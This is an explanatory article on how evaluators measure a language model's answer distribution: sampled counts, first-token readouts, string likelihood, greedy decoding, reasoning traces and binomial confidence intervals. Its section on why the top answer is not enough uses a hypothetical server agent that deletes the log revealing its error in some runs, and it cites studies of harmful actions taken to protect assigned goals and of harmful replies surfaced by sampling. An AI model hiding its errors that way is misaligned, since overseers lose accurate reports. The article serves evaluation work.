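# Sampled and deterministic readouts of a language model's answer distribution

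## What an answer distribution is and how it can be read

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability of each short piece of text that could come next. Chatbots and AI agents write by picking one of these pieces, adding it to the text and repeating the process, and most of them pick partly at random. If someone asks the same model the same question a hundred times, the answers will therefore differ in wording and often in substance. For example, 64 might amount to a yes, 27 to a no and 9 to neither. The model's answer distribution is the set of probabilities behind such counts, taken over every text the model could write in reply.

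Evaluators, who test what models do, can study a model's answer distribution in two ways. In a sampled readout, they collect many completions (full texts the model generates in response to a prompt), classify each one and report the frequencies. A deterministic readout involves no random draw. It uses either probabilities that the model computes anyway or the single text produced when the software always picks the most likely next piece of text. Deterministic readouts usually take much less computation, but whether they measure the same thing as sampled frequencies is a harder question.

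### From a prompt to a text

Before the model can process a prompt, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. All of them come from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The network then computes one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and don't sum to anything in particular, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities. For token $i$ with logit $z_i$,

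$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a number that the user or the operator sets.

Take the question *May an employer read an employee's private messages? Answer yes or no.* Suppose that only four tokens have any real chance of opening the reply: "Yes", "No", "It" and "I". Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, work through an example with four candidate tokens whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their candidates were the possible moves of a customer-support agent. With the same logits on the four openings, their arithmetic gives:

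| Temperature | "Yes" | "No" | "It" | "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The network's scores are the same in every row. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token and a high one spreads it out, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

Many systems also trim the distribution before they draw from it. Top-p sampling sorts the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the rest and rescales what remains. With $p = 0.9$ at temperature 1, it keeps "Yes", "No" and "It", which together reach 98.1%, and discards "I". If every reply that opens with "I" is a refusal ("I can't advise on that"), the trimmed model never refuses, although it would have refused about one time in fifty without trimming.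 Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that only an untrimmed draw at temperature 1 follows the model's own probabilities exactly.

After the software picks a token, it adds that token to the end of the prompt, and the network computes new scores from the longer text. After "It", the next token might be "depends", or it might be "is", followed by "not". This process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it.

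### Meanings, not strings

Nobody who asks about private messages cares whether the reply is "No", "No." or "It is not allowed". An answer distribution has to give one probability to everything that amounts to a no. Written out, the probability of answer $a$ to prompt $x$ under sampling settings $s$ is

$$P_s(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \,:\, \text{answer}(y) = a} P_s(y \mid x)$$

where the sum runs over all completions $y$ that express $a$. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) put this addition to work on language models: group the texts that mean the same, add up their likelihoods, and treat the result as the likelihood of the meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the plainest case. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three strings, and a measure that works on strings will report an uncertain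 model where there is only a choice of phrasing.

In the employer example, if half of the replies that open with "It" mean no and the other half mean "it depends", the answer distribution at temperature 1 is 63.7% yes, 27.3% no (20.2% plus half of 14.2%) and 9.0% neither. The last group includes refusals.

Nobody can carry out the sum for a real model, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible continuations of twenty tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count. Every readout is therefore an estimate or a shortcut. A readout also needs a way to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call this the field's Key Problem, because the best automatic tools for deciding are themselves language models. Farquhar and colleagues group two answers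 together when each entails the other. For a question about when a television service launched, their method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, and so rated the model as uncertain when, for most purposes, it wasn't. Answers to a yes/no question are easier to classify, though someone still has to decide how to count "generally no, with exceptions".

An answer distribution depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling settings, so a statement such as "the model answers yes 64% of the time" is incomplete unless it specifies all three. The same model, given the same prompt, opens with "I" in 0.1% or 7.9% of replies, depending on the temperature. The prompt's wording matters at least as much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that rephrasing a harmful request, with no attempt to trick the model, could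 change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

### Five ways to read it

**Greedy decoding** takes the most probable token at every step. This is usually what "temperature 0" means in practice, because the formula can't divide by zero and software picks the top token instead. For the employer question, greedy decoding produces a text that begins with "Yes", but a reader can't tell from the text whether "Yes" had a probability of 64% or 99%. Picking the most probable token at each step also doesn't guarantee the most probable text overall. Nor is greedy decoding perfectly repeatable on a shared server. Hydari and Iqbal describe how processing several users' requests in one batch can shift the logits slightly, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is picked and therefore the text that follows.

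**The first-token readout** is taken before the model generates any text. The evaluator looks up the probabilities of the permitted labels at the first position, here "Yes" and "No", and usually rescales them to sum to one. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 63.7% and 20.2%. Their sum, 83.9%, is the label mass, and rescaling gives 76% yes and 24% no. The same procedure works for options of any length in a forced-choice format, where the prompt lists the options and the model is told to answer with only a label such as A or B.

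**String likelihood** scores complete answers that the evaluator has written in advance. In the procedure Biderman and colleagues describe, the evaluator appends each answer to the prompt, runs the network once on the combined text, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditioned on everything before it. The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. Scoring $k$ candidate answers takes at most $k$ runs. A single-token answer doesn't need its own run, because its log-probability can be read from the run for any other answer.

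Long answers tend to have lower total probabilities because each extra token multiplies in another probability below one. Suppose the two candidates are "No, never", with a total log-probability of −4.4, and "Yes, if a court has ordered it", with −7.4. "No, never" has the higher total. But if each total is divided by the answer's length in characters (9 and 30), the scores become −0.49 and −0.25, and the "Yes" answer ranks first. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the probability of the whole answer and the second measures its average log-probability per character.

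The Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source program that Biderman and colleagues develop, reports both accuracy from raw totals ("acc") and accuracy after division by length in bytes ("acc_norm"). It computes both automatically for multiple-choice tasks, according to its guide *your first task*. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-3 mostly divided by the number of tokens. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that the harness does not do this because two models can split the same answer into different numbers of tokens, and their scores would then differ even if both gave the string the same probability. Another variant subtracts the answer's log-probability after an empty or neutral prompt such as "Answer:", which corrects for phrases that are common anyway. All these versions usually output one winning option per question, marked right or wrong, and the published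 score doesn't include the probabilities used to choose it.

**Counting classified completions** is the direct approach. The evaluator draws $n$ completions at the settings of interest, sorts them by meaning, and divides the count in each group by $n$. This requires only the text, and "it depends" and refusals get their own share instead of being lost in rescaling. Farquhar and colleagues, who drew ten completions per question, built a version of their method that uses only counts for GPT-4, which did not expose its probabilities at the time. It performed about as well as the version that used probabilities. Counting introduces sampling error, and small samples also give coarse estimates. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) includes a condition with five draws per question, which can only return multiples of 20%. The default in lm-evaluation-harness is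 coarser still, at one run per question according to its *Task Configuration Reference*.

**Stated percentages** come from asking the model for its distribution directly. The same 2025 study does this with a question about trust in vaccines, where the model should assign probabilities to "a lot", "somewhat", "not much" and "not at all" in a form like [0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05]. The method suits long lists of options. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) studied a traveller's preferences over 300 American airports. They judged both token probabilities and repeated sampling infeasible at that scale, so they had each model write all its percentages in one reply. That reply is itself sampled, so the percentages can vary between runs. For departures from Indianapolis, one run of Llama-3.3-70B gave nonzero probability to 19 destinations, and twenty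 runs together gave it to 32.

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises work in which the percentages stated by models were closer to the spread of opinion in human populations than token probabilities were. But a model can describe public opinion well and still answer the question itself in quite different proportions, and nothing in the procedure makes the percentages it states match how often it gives each answer.

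| Readout | Cost per question | Access needed | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | one completion | text | one answer, no frequencies |
| First-token readout | one run over the prompt | probabilities of the label tokens | a probability for each label |
| String likelihood | up to one run per candidate answer | log-probabilities of supplied text | a score for each candidate string |
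| Counting | $n$ completions and $n$ classifications | text | frequencies of meanings, with sampling error |
| Stated percentages | one completion, or a few to average | text | the model's description of a distribution |

The access column matters because many commercial services withhold token probabilities or restrict them.

### Why the top answer is not enough

In a hypothetical test, an AI agent that maintains a company's servers makes an error. In 3% of runs it deletes the log that would reveal the error, and in the other 97% it reports what happened. If every step of an honest report is the most likely step, greedy decoding produces an honest report every time. A single sampled run also has a 97% chance of producing one. Yet a company that puts the agent in this situation 10,000 times a month should expect about 300 deleted logs. If the next version of the model deletes the log in 6%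 of runs, the company should expect twice as many deletions, even though the most likely answer is still an honest report.

A language model produces actions the same way it produces opinions, by generating one token at a time. In Hydari and Iqbal's support agent, the software treats the generated text as a command, so a difference of a few tokens turns an order lookup into an escalation to a human. Some current safety tests use both sampled and deterministic readouts on the same scenario. For example, *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) computes the probability of a harmful choice from logits and also counts sampled actions.

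Angell and colleagues tested how often sampling produces harmful answers that greedy decoding doesn't show. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a prompt built to get around safety training), first using greedy decoding and then drawing 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them over 10,000 draws. Qwen2.5-7B had the same greedy rate, but its rate over 10,000 draws was 63.9%, about ten points lower than Llama's.

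The 74% should be read with caution. It is the share of requests with at least one hit, so it can only rise with more draws, and it depends on the automatic judge that labelled the outputs. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless text in 10,000, those errors alone would give about 63% of perfectly safe requests at least one hit. The per-request probability is more robust and can also be used to estimate harm in deployment. At a probability of one in a million, a service with a million such requests a day produces one harmful output a day on average.

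### Three open questions

Readouts disagree on real models. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared free generation, string likelihood, label probabilities and rating scales on the same items about irony, metaphor and other indirect language. Label probabilities were the most accurate readout for three of the four models, and free generation was the most accurate for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The models are now old, but a researcher who chooses the readout after seeing the results can still choose the conclusion that way.

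In the employer example, the first-token readout gave 76% yes, while the rate in the answer distribution was 64%. An evaluator needs to know why the two differ and for which prompts they would agree. Counting sampled answers can also mislead, since twenty completions could easily contain 15 yeses when the true rate is 64%. The evaluator therefore needs to know how many completions it takes to tell 64% from 76%, or to detect a 3% rate at all. Most evaluations compare two models, two system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) or two ways of training. If the first-token figure rises from 76% to 80% under a new system prompt, the evaluator needs to know whether the rate of yes answers also rises, and by how much.

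## Probability theory: when the readouts measure the same thing

For the employer question, the first-token readout gave 76% yes instead of 64% because it leaves out the roughly 16% of completions that open with "It" or "I".

Every completion has exactly one first token, so the probability of an answer is a sum over first tokens:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_v p(v \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, v)$$

Here $p(v \mid x)$ is the probability that a completion of prompt $x$ begins with token $v$, and $P(a \mid x, v)$ is the share of those completions that express answer $a$. As an evaluator draws more completions, the sampled frequencies converge to the left-hand side. The first-token readout keeps only the right-hand terms in which $v$ is an answer label, and assumes that a completion beginning with a label gives the corresponding answer.

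The two results are equal under these conditions:

- The label settles the answer, so that a completion opening with A always ends up answering A.
- The label mass is one. If it is only close to one, the results are close.
- The evaluator adds up all the tokens that stand for the same answer, such as "Yes" and "yes".
- The probabilities reflect the same temperature and truncation as the sampled completions.

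When all these conditions hold, the first-token readout gives in one run the number that repeated sampling would approach. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this readout for tests without written reasoning where the prompt gets the model to put its answer in the first token. The readout removes the noise that random sampling would add to each question's score.

### A worked example

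Suppose a prompt offers options A and B. The first token is "A" with probability 0.30, "B" with probability 0.20 and "I" with probability 0.50. Completions that open with a label give that label as their final answer. Those that open with "I" end in A 20% of the time, B 60% and a refusal 20%.

| Answer | Opens with the label | Opens with "I" | Sampled, in the limit | First token, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
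| A | 0.30 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Refusal | – | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.10 | – |

B wins under sampling, but A wins under the first-token readout. Refusals account for only part of the gap. If the evaluator drops refusals from the sampled results too, A gets 0.40/0.90, or 44%, still far from the first-token readout's 60%. The rest of the gap comes from completions that open with "I" and then pick an option, because they favour B much more than completions that open with a label do.

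Dropping refusals from both sides is still the fairer comparison. For this reason, *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* separates the sampled rate of harmful choices among all responses from the sampled rate among responses that choose either option. The first rate equals the second multiplied by the share of responses that choose either option. Rescaling the label probabilities sets that share to one, so the rescaled probabilities can only correspond to the second rate.

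### Label mass and rescaling

The size of the error follows from the label mass. Write $m$ for the label mass, $q$ for the rescaled first-token distribution and $r$ for the answer distribution among completions that open with any other token. If labels settle the answer, then

$$P = m\,q + (1-m)\,r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{TV}(P, q) = (1-m)\,\mathrm{TV}(q, r)$$

where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. In the example $m$ is 0.50 and the distance between $q$ and $r$ is 0.40, which gives an error of 0.20. The distance between two distributions can't exceed one, so the error can't exceed $1-m$. A label mass of 0.98 therefore keeps every answer's probability within two percentage points of the truth, whatever the other completions contain.

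By a similar calculation, a label that leads by $g$ after rescaling is certain to be the most likely answer if the label mass $m$ is above $1/(1+g)$. The lead in the example is 0.20, so the label mass would have to be above 0.83. In the employer question, "Yes" leads by 0.52, which lowers the threshold to 0.66. The actual label mass is 0.84, so "Yes" is the most likely answer, even though the 76% rate is wrong.

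Rescaled figures can be correct even when label mass is low. If the completions that open with "I" split between A and B in the same proportion as the labels do, the rescaled ratio is still right. But the first-token probabilities don't measure that split, and an evaluator who publishes only the rescaled numbers omits the low label mass that would warn readers of a possible problem.

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, keep that sign by reporting the label mass for each setting, which they call "coverage". They asked models to choose how many game tokens to take from a shared pool or contribute to a common fund. They flag results with coverage below 0.90 and exclude them from any analysis that needs the whole distribution. But the interface they used returns only the five most probable output tokens, and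 some of their prompts allow 31 different answers. A model that spreads its probability over many numbers can fail the check even if it always replies with a valid number, so the rule tends to exclude the cases where the probability is most spread out.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, takes the 20 most probable first tokens, keeps the option letters among them and gives each missing option a capped share of the probability outside those 20. If none of the option letters is usable, it gives every option the same probability. These equal probabilities look like a respondent with no preference, but the evidence is only that the model was unlikely to start its answer with an option letter.

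*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) puts the leftover probability in a category called OTHER without rescaling. In the worked example, this gives A 0.30, B 0.20 and OTHER 0.50. A still wrongly leads B, but a reader can see that half the probability is unaccounted for.

The choice between raw and rescaled probabilities can change a published result considerably. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from both. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on one prompt for classifying film reviews, the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with rescaled ones. That was the largest shift among 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and the average shift was 0.149.

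### When a token is only part of an answer

A label can open a completion without being its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, a 2025 paper on first-token scoring, has a neat example: "A possible answer could be C". The first token is a valid label, so label mass looks fine, but the "A" is an article. High label mass is therefore no guarantee unless labels also settle the answer. The formula for a choice between two labels makes the dependence plain. If $w$ is the probability of label A, $q_1$ the share of completions opening with A that end in answer A, and $q_0$ the share opening with B that end in A, then

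$$P(\text{A}) = q_0 + (q_1 - q_0)\,w$$

This equals $w$ for every $w$ only if $q_1 = 1$ and $q_0 = 0$. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions* uses the same formula to connect the label a model chooses with the action it then takes.

When an answer spans several tokens, the most likely first token may not begin the most likely answer. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) uses the labels SUPPORTS, which the tokenizer splits into "S", "UPPORT" and "S", and REFUTES, which it splits into "REF" and "UTES". Suppose "S" has probability 0.50 but leads to SUPPORTS only 70% of the time, while "REF" has probability 0.45 and always leads to REFUTES. SUPPORTS then has probability 0.35 and REFUTES has probability 0.45, even though "S" is the more likely first token. The researchers saw such reversals, though rarely, and scored the full labels.

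String likelihood distinguishes answers that share a first token, provided the evaluator also checks where the answer ends. Some of the models that Montero-Porras and colleagues tested write "23" as "2" followed by "3". For example, "2" might come first with probability 0.50, after which the text stops 10% of the time, continues with "0" 60% of the time and continues with "3" 30% of the time. The answer 2 then has probability 0.05, 20 has 0.30 and 23 has 0.15. A plain first-token readout would assign all 0.50 to the number 2.

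Qiu and colleagues use a check that takes less compute. They keep an answer's first-token probability if every later token of the answer is the model's top choice at its position, and otherwise set it to zero. As they note, the first-token probability is an upper bound on the probability of the full answer. The check doesn't measure how far the full answer's probability falls below that bound. For example, a two-token answer might have a first-token probability of 0.60. If the second token then has a probability of 0.55, it is the top choice and the estimate stays at 0.60, although the true probability of the answer is 0.33. If the second token has a probability of 0.45 and a rival token has 0.50, the estimate drops to zero, although the true probability is 0.27.

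The opposite error is to miss some of an answer's tokens. Suppose the label "A" has probability 0.35, the same letter with a space in front has 0.20, and "B" has 0.45. An evaluator who looks up only "A" and "B" gets 44% and 56% after rescaling, while the correct figures are 55% and 45%. A model can also produce the same string from different tokens, for example "Yes" as one token or as "Y" followed by "es". *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) argues in general for adding up the probabilities of all the tokenisations of a string. Counting sampled completions includes them automatically, because each completion is classified by its text, however it was tokenised.

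### Temperature and truncation

For two labels whose logits differ by a margin $d$, the rescaled probability at temperature $T$ is $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$. A margin of 0.41 gives 60% at temperature 1 and 66% at 0.6, which is the temperature DeepSeek reports for its web interface, according to Aboulalaâ. An evaluator can make this correction without running the model again.

Label mass is harder to handle because temperature acts on all the tokens together. In the A/B/"I" example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "I" from 50% to 66%, so the label mass falls to 34%. Temperature also changes the probabilities of every later token, so the shares of A, B and refusal after "I" would change too, by amounts that the first token's probabilities don't determine.

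Truncation can remove an answer's label. With top-p set at 0.75, the software keeps "I" and "A" and discards "B". If the shares after "I" don't change, sampling gives A 50%, B 37.5% and refusal 12.5%. A first-token readout of the trimmed probabilities gives A 100%, because A is the only remaining label. Matching the settings is necessary, but it doesn't correct for low label mass.

Evaluators often ask a question in several wordings and average the results. Here they have to average the probabilities, not the margins. If one wording gives a margin of 4 and another a margin of −1, the probabilities are 98% and 27%, which average 63%. The average margin is 1.5, which converts to 82%. With equal numbers of completions from each wording, the sampled frequency would approach 63%.

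### Greedy decoding and the most likely answer

Besides hiding the distribution, greedy decoding may not show the most likely answer. Return to the A/B/"I" example and suppose that the word after "I" decides the outcome:

| Word after "I" | Probability after "I" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "can't" | 0.20 | refusal |
| "think", "would", "lean", "favour" | 0.15 each | B |
| "prefer", "choose" | 0.10 each | A |

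These are the same shares as before. Greedy decoding picks "I", the most likely first token, then "can't", the most likely second token, and refuses. Sampling produces a refusal in only 10% of completions. After "I", four continuations lead to B and one leads to a refusal, but greedy decoding compares them individually and doesn't add up the probabilities of the four that lead to B.

A better search for the most probable text wouldn't find the most likely answer. If each completion that starts with a label is only that label, the most probable text is "A", at 0.30. The most likely answer is B, at 0.50, because several less probable texts give that answer. In this example, the first-token readout gives A, greedy decoding gives a refusal, and counting sampled answers gives B.

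If the text produced by greedy decoding has a probability above one half, its answer must be the most likely one, because all other answers together have a probability below one half. Short answers can reach that level, but long texts almost never do. If the top token has a 90% chance at each of 50 steps, for example, the whole text has a probability of about 0.5%. Its answer may still be the most likely one, but the text's probability no longer guarantees it.

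Greedy decoding picks the most likely answer when answers are one token long, but it can still distort an average over many questions. In Miller's example of a true/false test, the probability of a correct answer varies evenly from one third to one across the questions. The model's average score under sampling is 67%. Under greedy decoding it is 75%, because the model gets full marks on every question where that probability is above one half and zero on the rest.

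### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a reasoning trace before the final answer, so the first token usually starts the reasoning and can be highly predictable without revealing the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), a paper on training models with automatically checked answers, reports that Gemma4-31B-it puts 99.5% of its first-token probability on one opening. When forced to start with other openings from its top 20, the model answered correctly about as often. But for one base model, which had not gone through this training, accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely opening to 55% with the twentieth.

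The answer distribution is now an average over reasoning traces. With $z$ for a complete trace,

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, z)$$

This is the earlier sum, taken over whole traces instead of first tokens. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) defines the same average and distinguishes it from the "non-thinking" probability, which an evaluator gets by asking for the answer immediately. The non-thinking probability corresponds to the term for an empty trace, which has a weight near zero if the model always reasons first.

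Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70% when it has to answer immediately. When it reasons first, 40% of its traces leave A at 95% and the other 60% leave A at 10%. The probability of A averaged over the traces is then 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.10, or 44%. Probability theory doesn't require the 70% and the 44% to be close. They could be close if the reasoning only elaborates on the answer the model would have given immediately, but an evaluator has to check this by experiment.

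The immediate answer can be worth knowing, for instance when an application runs the model with reasoning switched off. Montero-Porras and colleagues switched off reasoning in the GPT models they tested so that they could read the choice from token probabilities. Their results describe those models with reasoning off, and the same models might choose differently after reasoning.

### The hybrid readout

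An evaluator who can see token probabilities doesn't have to choose between counting and reading them. In a hybrid readout, the evaluator samples $n$ traces, reads $h(z) = P(a \mid x, z)$ after each one, and averages:

$$\hat{P}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(z_i)$$

The model produces each trace $z$ with probability $P(z \mid x)$, so the expected value of $h$ is the sum in the previous formula. The hybrid readout therefore estimates the same quantity as counting.

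It is also at least as precise. Counting records a 1 if the completion gives answer $a$ and a 0 if it doesn't. With $p$ for the true probability, the variance of one such record is $p(1-p)$, which splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \mathrm{Var}[h(z)] + \mathrm{E}\big[h(z)\,(1-h(z))\big]$$

The first part comes from differences between traces. The second comes from randomly drawing an answer after the trace is finished. The hybrid readout removes the second part by using the answer's probability instead of drawing an answer, so its variance with $n$ independent traces is $\mathrm{Var}[h(z)]/n$.

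Take traces that leave the answer at 0.9 or 0.1 equally often. The true probability is 0.5, so counting has a variance of 0.25 per draw. The hybrid values are always 0.4 away from the mean, which gives a variance of 0.16. An evaluator gets the same precision from 64 traces as from 100 counted completions. The gain depends entirely on how much uncertainty remains after the reasoning:

| Probability of the answer after a trace (equally often) | Variance per draw, counting | Variance per draw, hybrid | Traces that match 100 counted completions |
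|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 64 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 96 |
| 1 or 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100 |

In the last row every trace determines the answer, so there is nothing left to remove. Traces that end in "so the answer must be B" come close. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) cites evidence that, after a reasoning trace, the probability of the sampled answer mainly reflects whether it is consistent with the trace. For models whose traces reach a firm conclusion, the saving will probably be small.

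The general principle, called Rao–Blackwellization, is that replacing an estimate with its expected value given part of the random outcome can't increase its variance. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies this token by token to a measure of how far apart two language models are. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) disputes that paper's guarantee. The measure is a sum over tokens, and reducing the variance of each term can change how the terms vary together, which can increase the variance of the sum. This objection doesn't apply to the hybrid readout because it replaces a single quantity, the final answer, once per trace.

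To read labels where the answer begins, the evaluator still needs high label mass, all the tokens for each answer, and the temperature that the model would use to draw the answer. For an answer of several tokens, the evaluator can compute the string likelihood after the trace, as in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026). In that study, the answers are whole numbers inside a box command, and the score stops at the last digit. An evaluator who wants the probability of exactly 12 should also score the closing bracket, because otherwise the result includes the probability of longer numbers that start with 12, such as 125.

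### Traces cut short

Long traces take a lot of compute, so evaluators sometimes stop them early and ask for the answer. *STEP* (2026) describes a common method: cut the trace after some step, append "Final Answer:" and read the probabilities of the options. These are the probabilities of the answers the model would give if it had to stop there, which may differ from the answer it would reach by continuing.

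*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) defines a distribution of final answers over all the ways the model could continue from the first $k$ tokens of a trace, and estimates it by sampling continuations. Averaged over the possible first $k$ tokens, this distribution equals the full answer distribution for every $k$. Forced answers don't have this property. Suppose a model has guessed A but hasn't checked it. Forcing an answer may give A a probability of 80%, even though 70% of the continuations would find a mistake and switch to B, leaving A at 30%. In one trace from the paper, the leading answer similarly changes from 12 early on to 18 later.

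Forcing an answer can still work well for scoring accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small models to reason about multiple-choice science questions within 256 tokens, and first scored only the first character of each reply. Average accuracy was 14%, compared with 80% for prompts that didn't ask for reasoning, because most replies began with words such as "The" or "Let". They then added "Final answer:" to the end of the same replies and had each model produce one of the four letters, which raised accuracy to 81%. This fixed the scoring but doesn't show that the forced letters match the distribution of answers after unlimited reasoning. It also prevented the models from refusing to answer.

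Discarding unfinished traces biases the estimate if long traces tend to end differently from short ones. Suppose 80% of traces finish within the limit and give A 75% of the time, while the other 20% would have given A 25% of the time. The true rate of A is 65%, but the rate among finished traces is 75%, and sampling more traces under the same limit would only make that estimate more precise. Counting unfinished traces as a separate outcome gives 60% A and 20% unresolved, which places the true rate between 60% and 80%.

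## Sampling theory: how many completions an estimate needs

If every trace finishes and every answer is classified correctly, the only error in a sampled readout comes from chance. For one prompt under one condition, the size of that error depends on the number of completions and the answer's true probability.

### The standard error of one rate

Counting records each completion as a 1 or a 0, with variance $p(1-p)$ for an answer whose true probability is $p$. The variances of independent records add up, so the sum of $n$ records has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get a rate divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the standard error:

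$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With many completions, the observed rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. The standard error is largest at $p = 0.5$, which makes that the safe value for planning:

| Completions | Standard error at $p = 0.5$ | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | ±31 points |
| 100 | 0.050 | ±9.8 points |
| 400 | 0.025 | ±4.9 points |
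| 10,000 | 0.005 | ±1.0 point |

A margin of exactly five points takes 385 completions. Halving the margin takes four times as many, because $n$ is under a square root.

In the employer example, the answer distribution had 64% yes and the first-token readout gave 76%. With 62 completions, the margin of error is 12 points, the same as the gap between the two figures. This is too few completions to tell them apart reliably, because the observed rate will be above 64% about half the time, and the interval around it will then usually include 76%. The evaluator needs about 107 completions for an 80% chance of excluding 76%.

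The formula assumes that each completion is drawn independently. If a service caches its reply to a prompt and returns it every time the prompt is repeated, a hundred requests yield one observation. Similarly, Miller warns against treating $K$ answers to each of $N$ questions as $KN$ independent observations of the model's average score. He also advises against lowering the temperature to make scores less noisy, because that changes the answer distribution.

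### Small counts and extreme rates

Evaluators don't know $p$, so the usual interval, called the Wald interval, uses the observed rate in the formula instead. This fails badly for rare behaviour. The server agent deletes its log in 3% of runs, so 40% of samples of 30 runs contain no deletions. The Wald interval for those samples is centred on 0% and has zero width.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of a nominal 95% Wald interval, which is how often it contains the true rate. At a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 draws but only 91.9% with 40. At a true rate of 0.5%, it climbs to 94.5% at 591 draws and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one hit, which are about 15% of all samples at that size. The upper limit of their interval is 0.5006% with 591 draws, just above the true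 rate, and 0.4997% with 592, just below it. Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when the expected numbers of hits and misses are both at least five, but Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still fall to 87.5% or lower in large samples that meet this rule.

Better intervals are easy to compute. The Wilson interval contains every rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from $p$ itself. For $X$ hits in $n$ completions, with $\hat{p} = X/n$ and $\kappa = 1.96$, its limits are

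$$\frac{X + \kappa^2/2}{n + \kappa^2} \pm \frac{\kappa\sqrt{n}}{n+\kappa^2}\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + \frac{\kappa^2}{4n}}$$

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which $X$ or fewer hits would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which $X$ or more hits would have a 2.5% chance.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over the possible rates. With a Beta$(a, b)$ prior, the distribution after $X$ hits in $n$ completions is Beta$(a + X,\ b + n - X)$, and the interval is its central 95%. The Jeffreys interval sets both $a$ and $b$ to one half. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fits a beta distribution to each prompt in this way, for instance to measure how often a model refuses a particular harmful request.

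If 2 of 20 completions are harmful, the four methods give:

| Method | 95% interval for the harmful rate |
|---|---|
| Wald | −3.1% to 23.1% |
| Wilson | 2.8% to 30.1% |
| Exact | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| Jeffreys | 2.1% to 28.4% |

The Wald interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit is well below the others. The beta distribution also gives the probability that the harmful rate exceeds a chosen threshold, which an interval can't. Starting from a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the probability that the rate is above 5% is 92%.

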